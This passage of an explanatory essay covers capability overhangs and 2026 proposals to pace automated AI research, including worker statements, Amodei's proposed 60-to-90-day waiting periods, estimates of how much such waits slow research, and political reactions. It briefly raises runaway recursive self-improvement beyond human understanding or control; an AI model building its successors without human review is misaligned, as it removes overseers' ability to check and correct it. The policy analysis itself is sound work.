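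The argument assumes that everything else improves at the same rate during the delay. That is doubtful if AI speeds up AI research, because systems without memory would be less useful researchers, and everything else might reach only 10 after four years. The delay would also have given people three more years to prepare. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, then at the research group AI Impacts, looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after an interruption, and found none. Few of those technologies had parts that kept improving while one was missing, so his search weakens the general argument more than it weakens this example.

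Larger models can create an overhang too. A laboratory that keeps buying processors while its methods remain wasteful will have a great deal of computing power ready when someone finds a sample-efficient method. This inference from the same logic gives people who worry about sudden jumps a reason to work on sample efficiency early, even though greater efficiency makes dangerous skills easier to learn.

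### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

Automated AI research would affect the timing of every other capability, and in 2026 many of the people working on it asked for a way to control its speed. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* counted 1,273 verified signatories to "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories warn that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this is a request to prepare, not to slow down now. The statement is much milder than a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on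 developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met and had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

The signatories want government help because no company or country can slow the field alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. A laboratory that stopped would fall behind its rivals. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown on the same day in September that the company reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

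In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that developers should pursue that ability "very carefully, if at all". He believes an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reach critical capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His caution is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's business plan, which depends on AI improving AI.

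Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), tries to make the two compatible by proposing speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people. Ordinary help from AI would remain legal. Under the proposed law, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, although the model could do safety work during that time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

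How much such a wait slows research depends on how often new models arrive and how much better they are. Suppose a new model arrives every 120 days and does research twice as fast as the old one. For each day of waiting, the laboratory loses half a day of the new model's work:

- 14 days: 7 ÷ 120 ≈ 6% of the research
- 60 days: 30 ÷ 120 = 25%
- 90 days: 45 ÷ 120 ≈ 38%

A two-week wait therefore mainly gives a laboratory time to study the new model. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks the wait would still prevent a runaway loop, in which each model starts work on the next without review. A longer wait could change a laboratory's choice of target. If it reduced a twofold speed-up by a quarter, the automated researcher would make the staff only 1.5 times as fast, the break-even point in the earlier six-year example. The laboratory would then gain nothing by building the automated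 researcher before starting on continual learning.

Agreement on any of this looks distant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed pacing but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would do little to slow automated research, because a laboratory can use its unreleased models internally. When Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to pause, Reece (2026) noted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a pause would be convenient for a company whose revenue would continue. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing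 the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely at all.

A waiting period would also need a clear definition of safety work. Calibration research would probably qualify and continual learning probably wouldn't, but a method that improves generalisation could be described either way. Developers would have an incentive to call it safety work, so a regulator would need something like Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, with better measures of capability. The starting date could also be a problem, because Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training and a model that learns continually has no such date.
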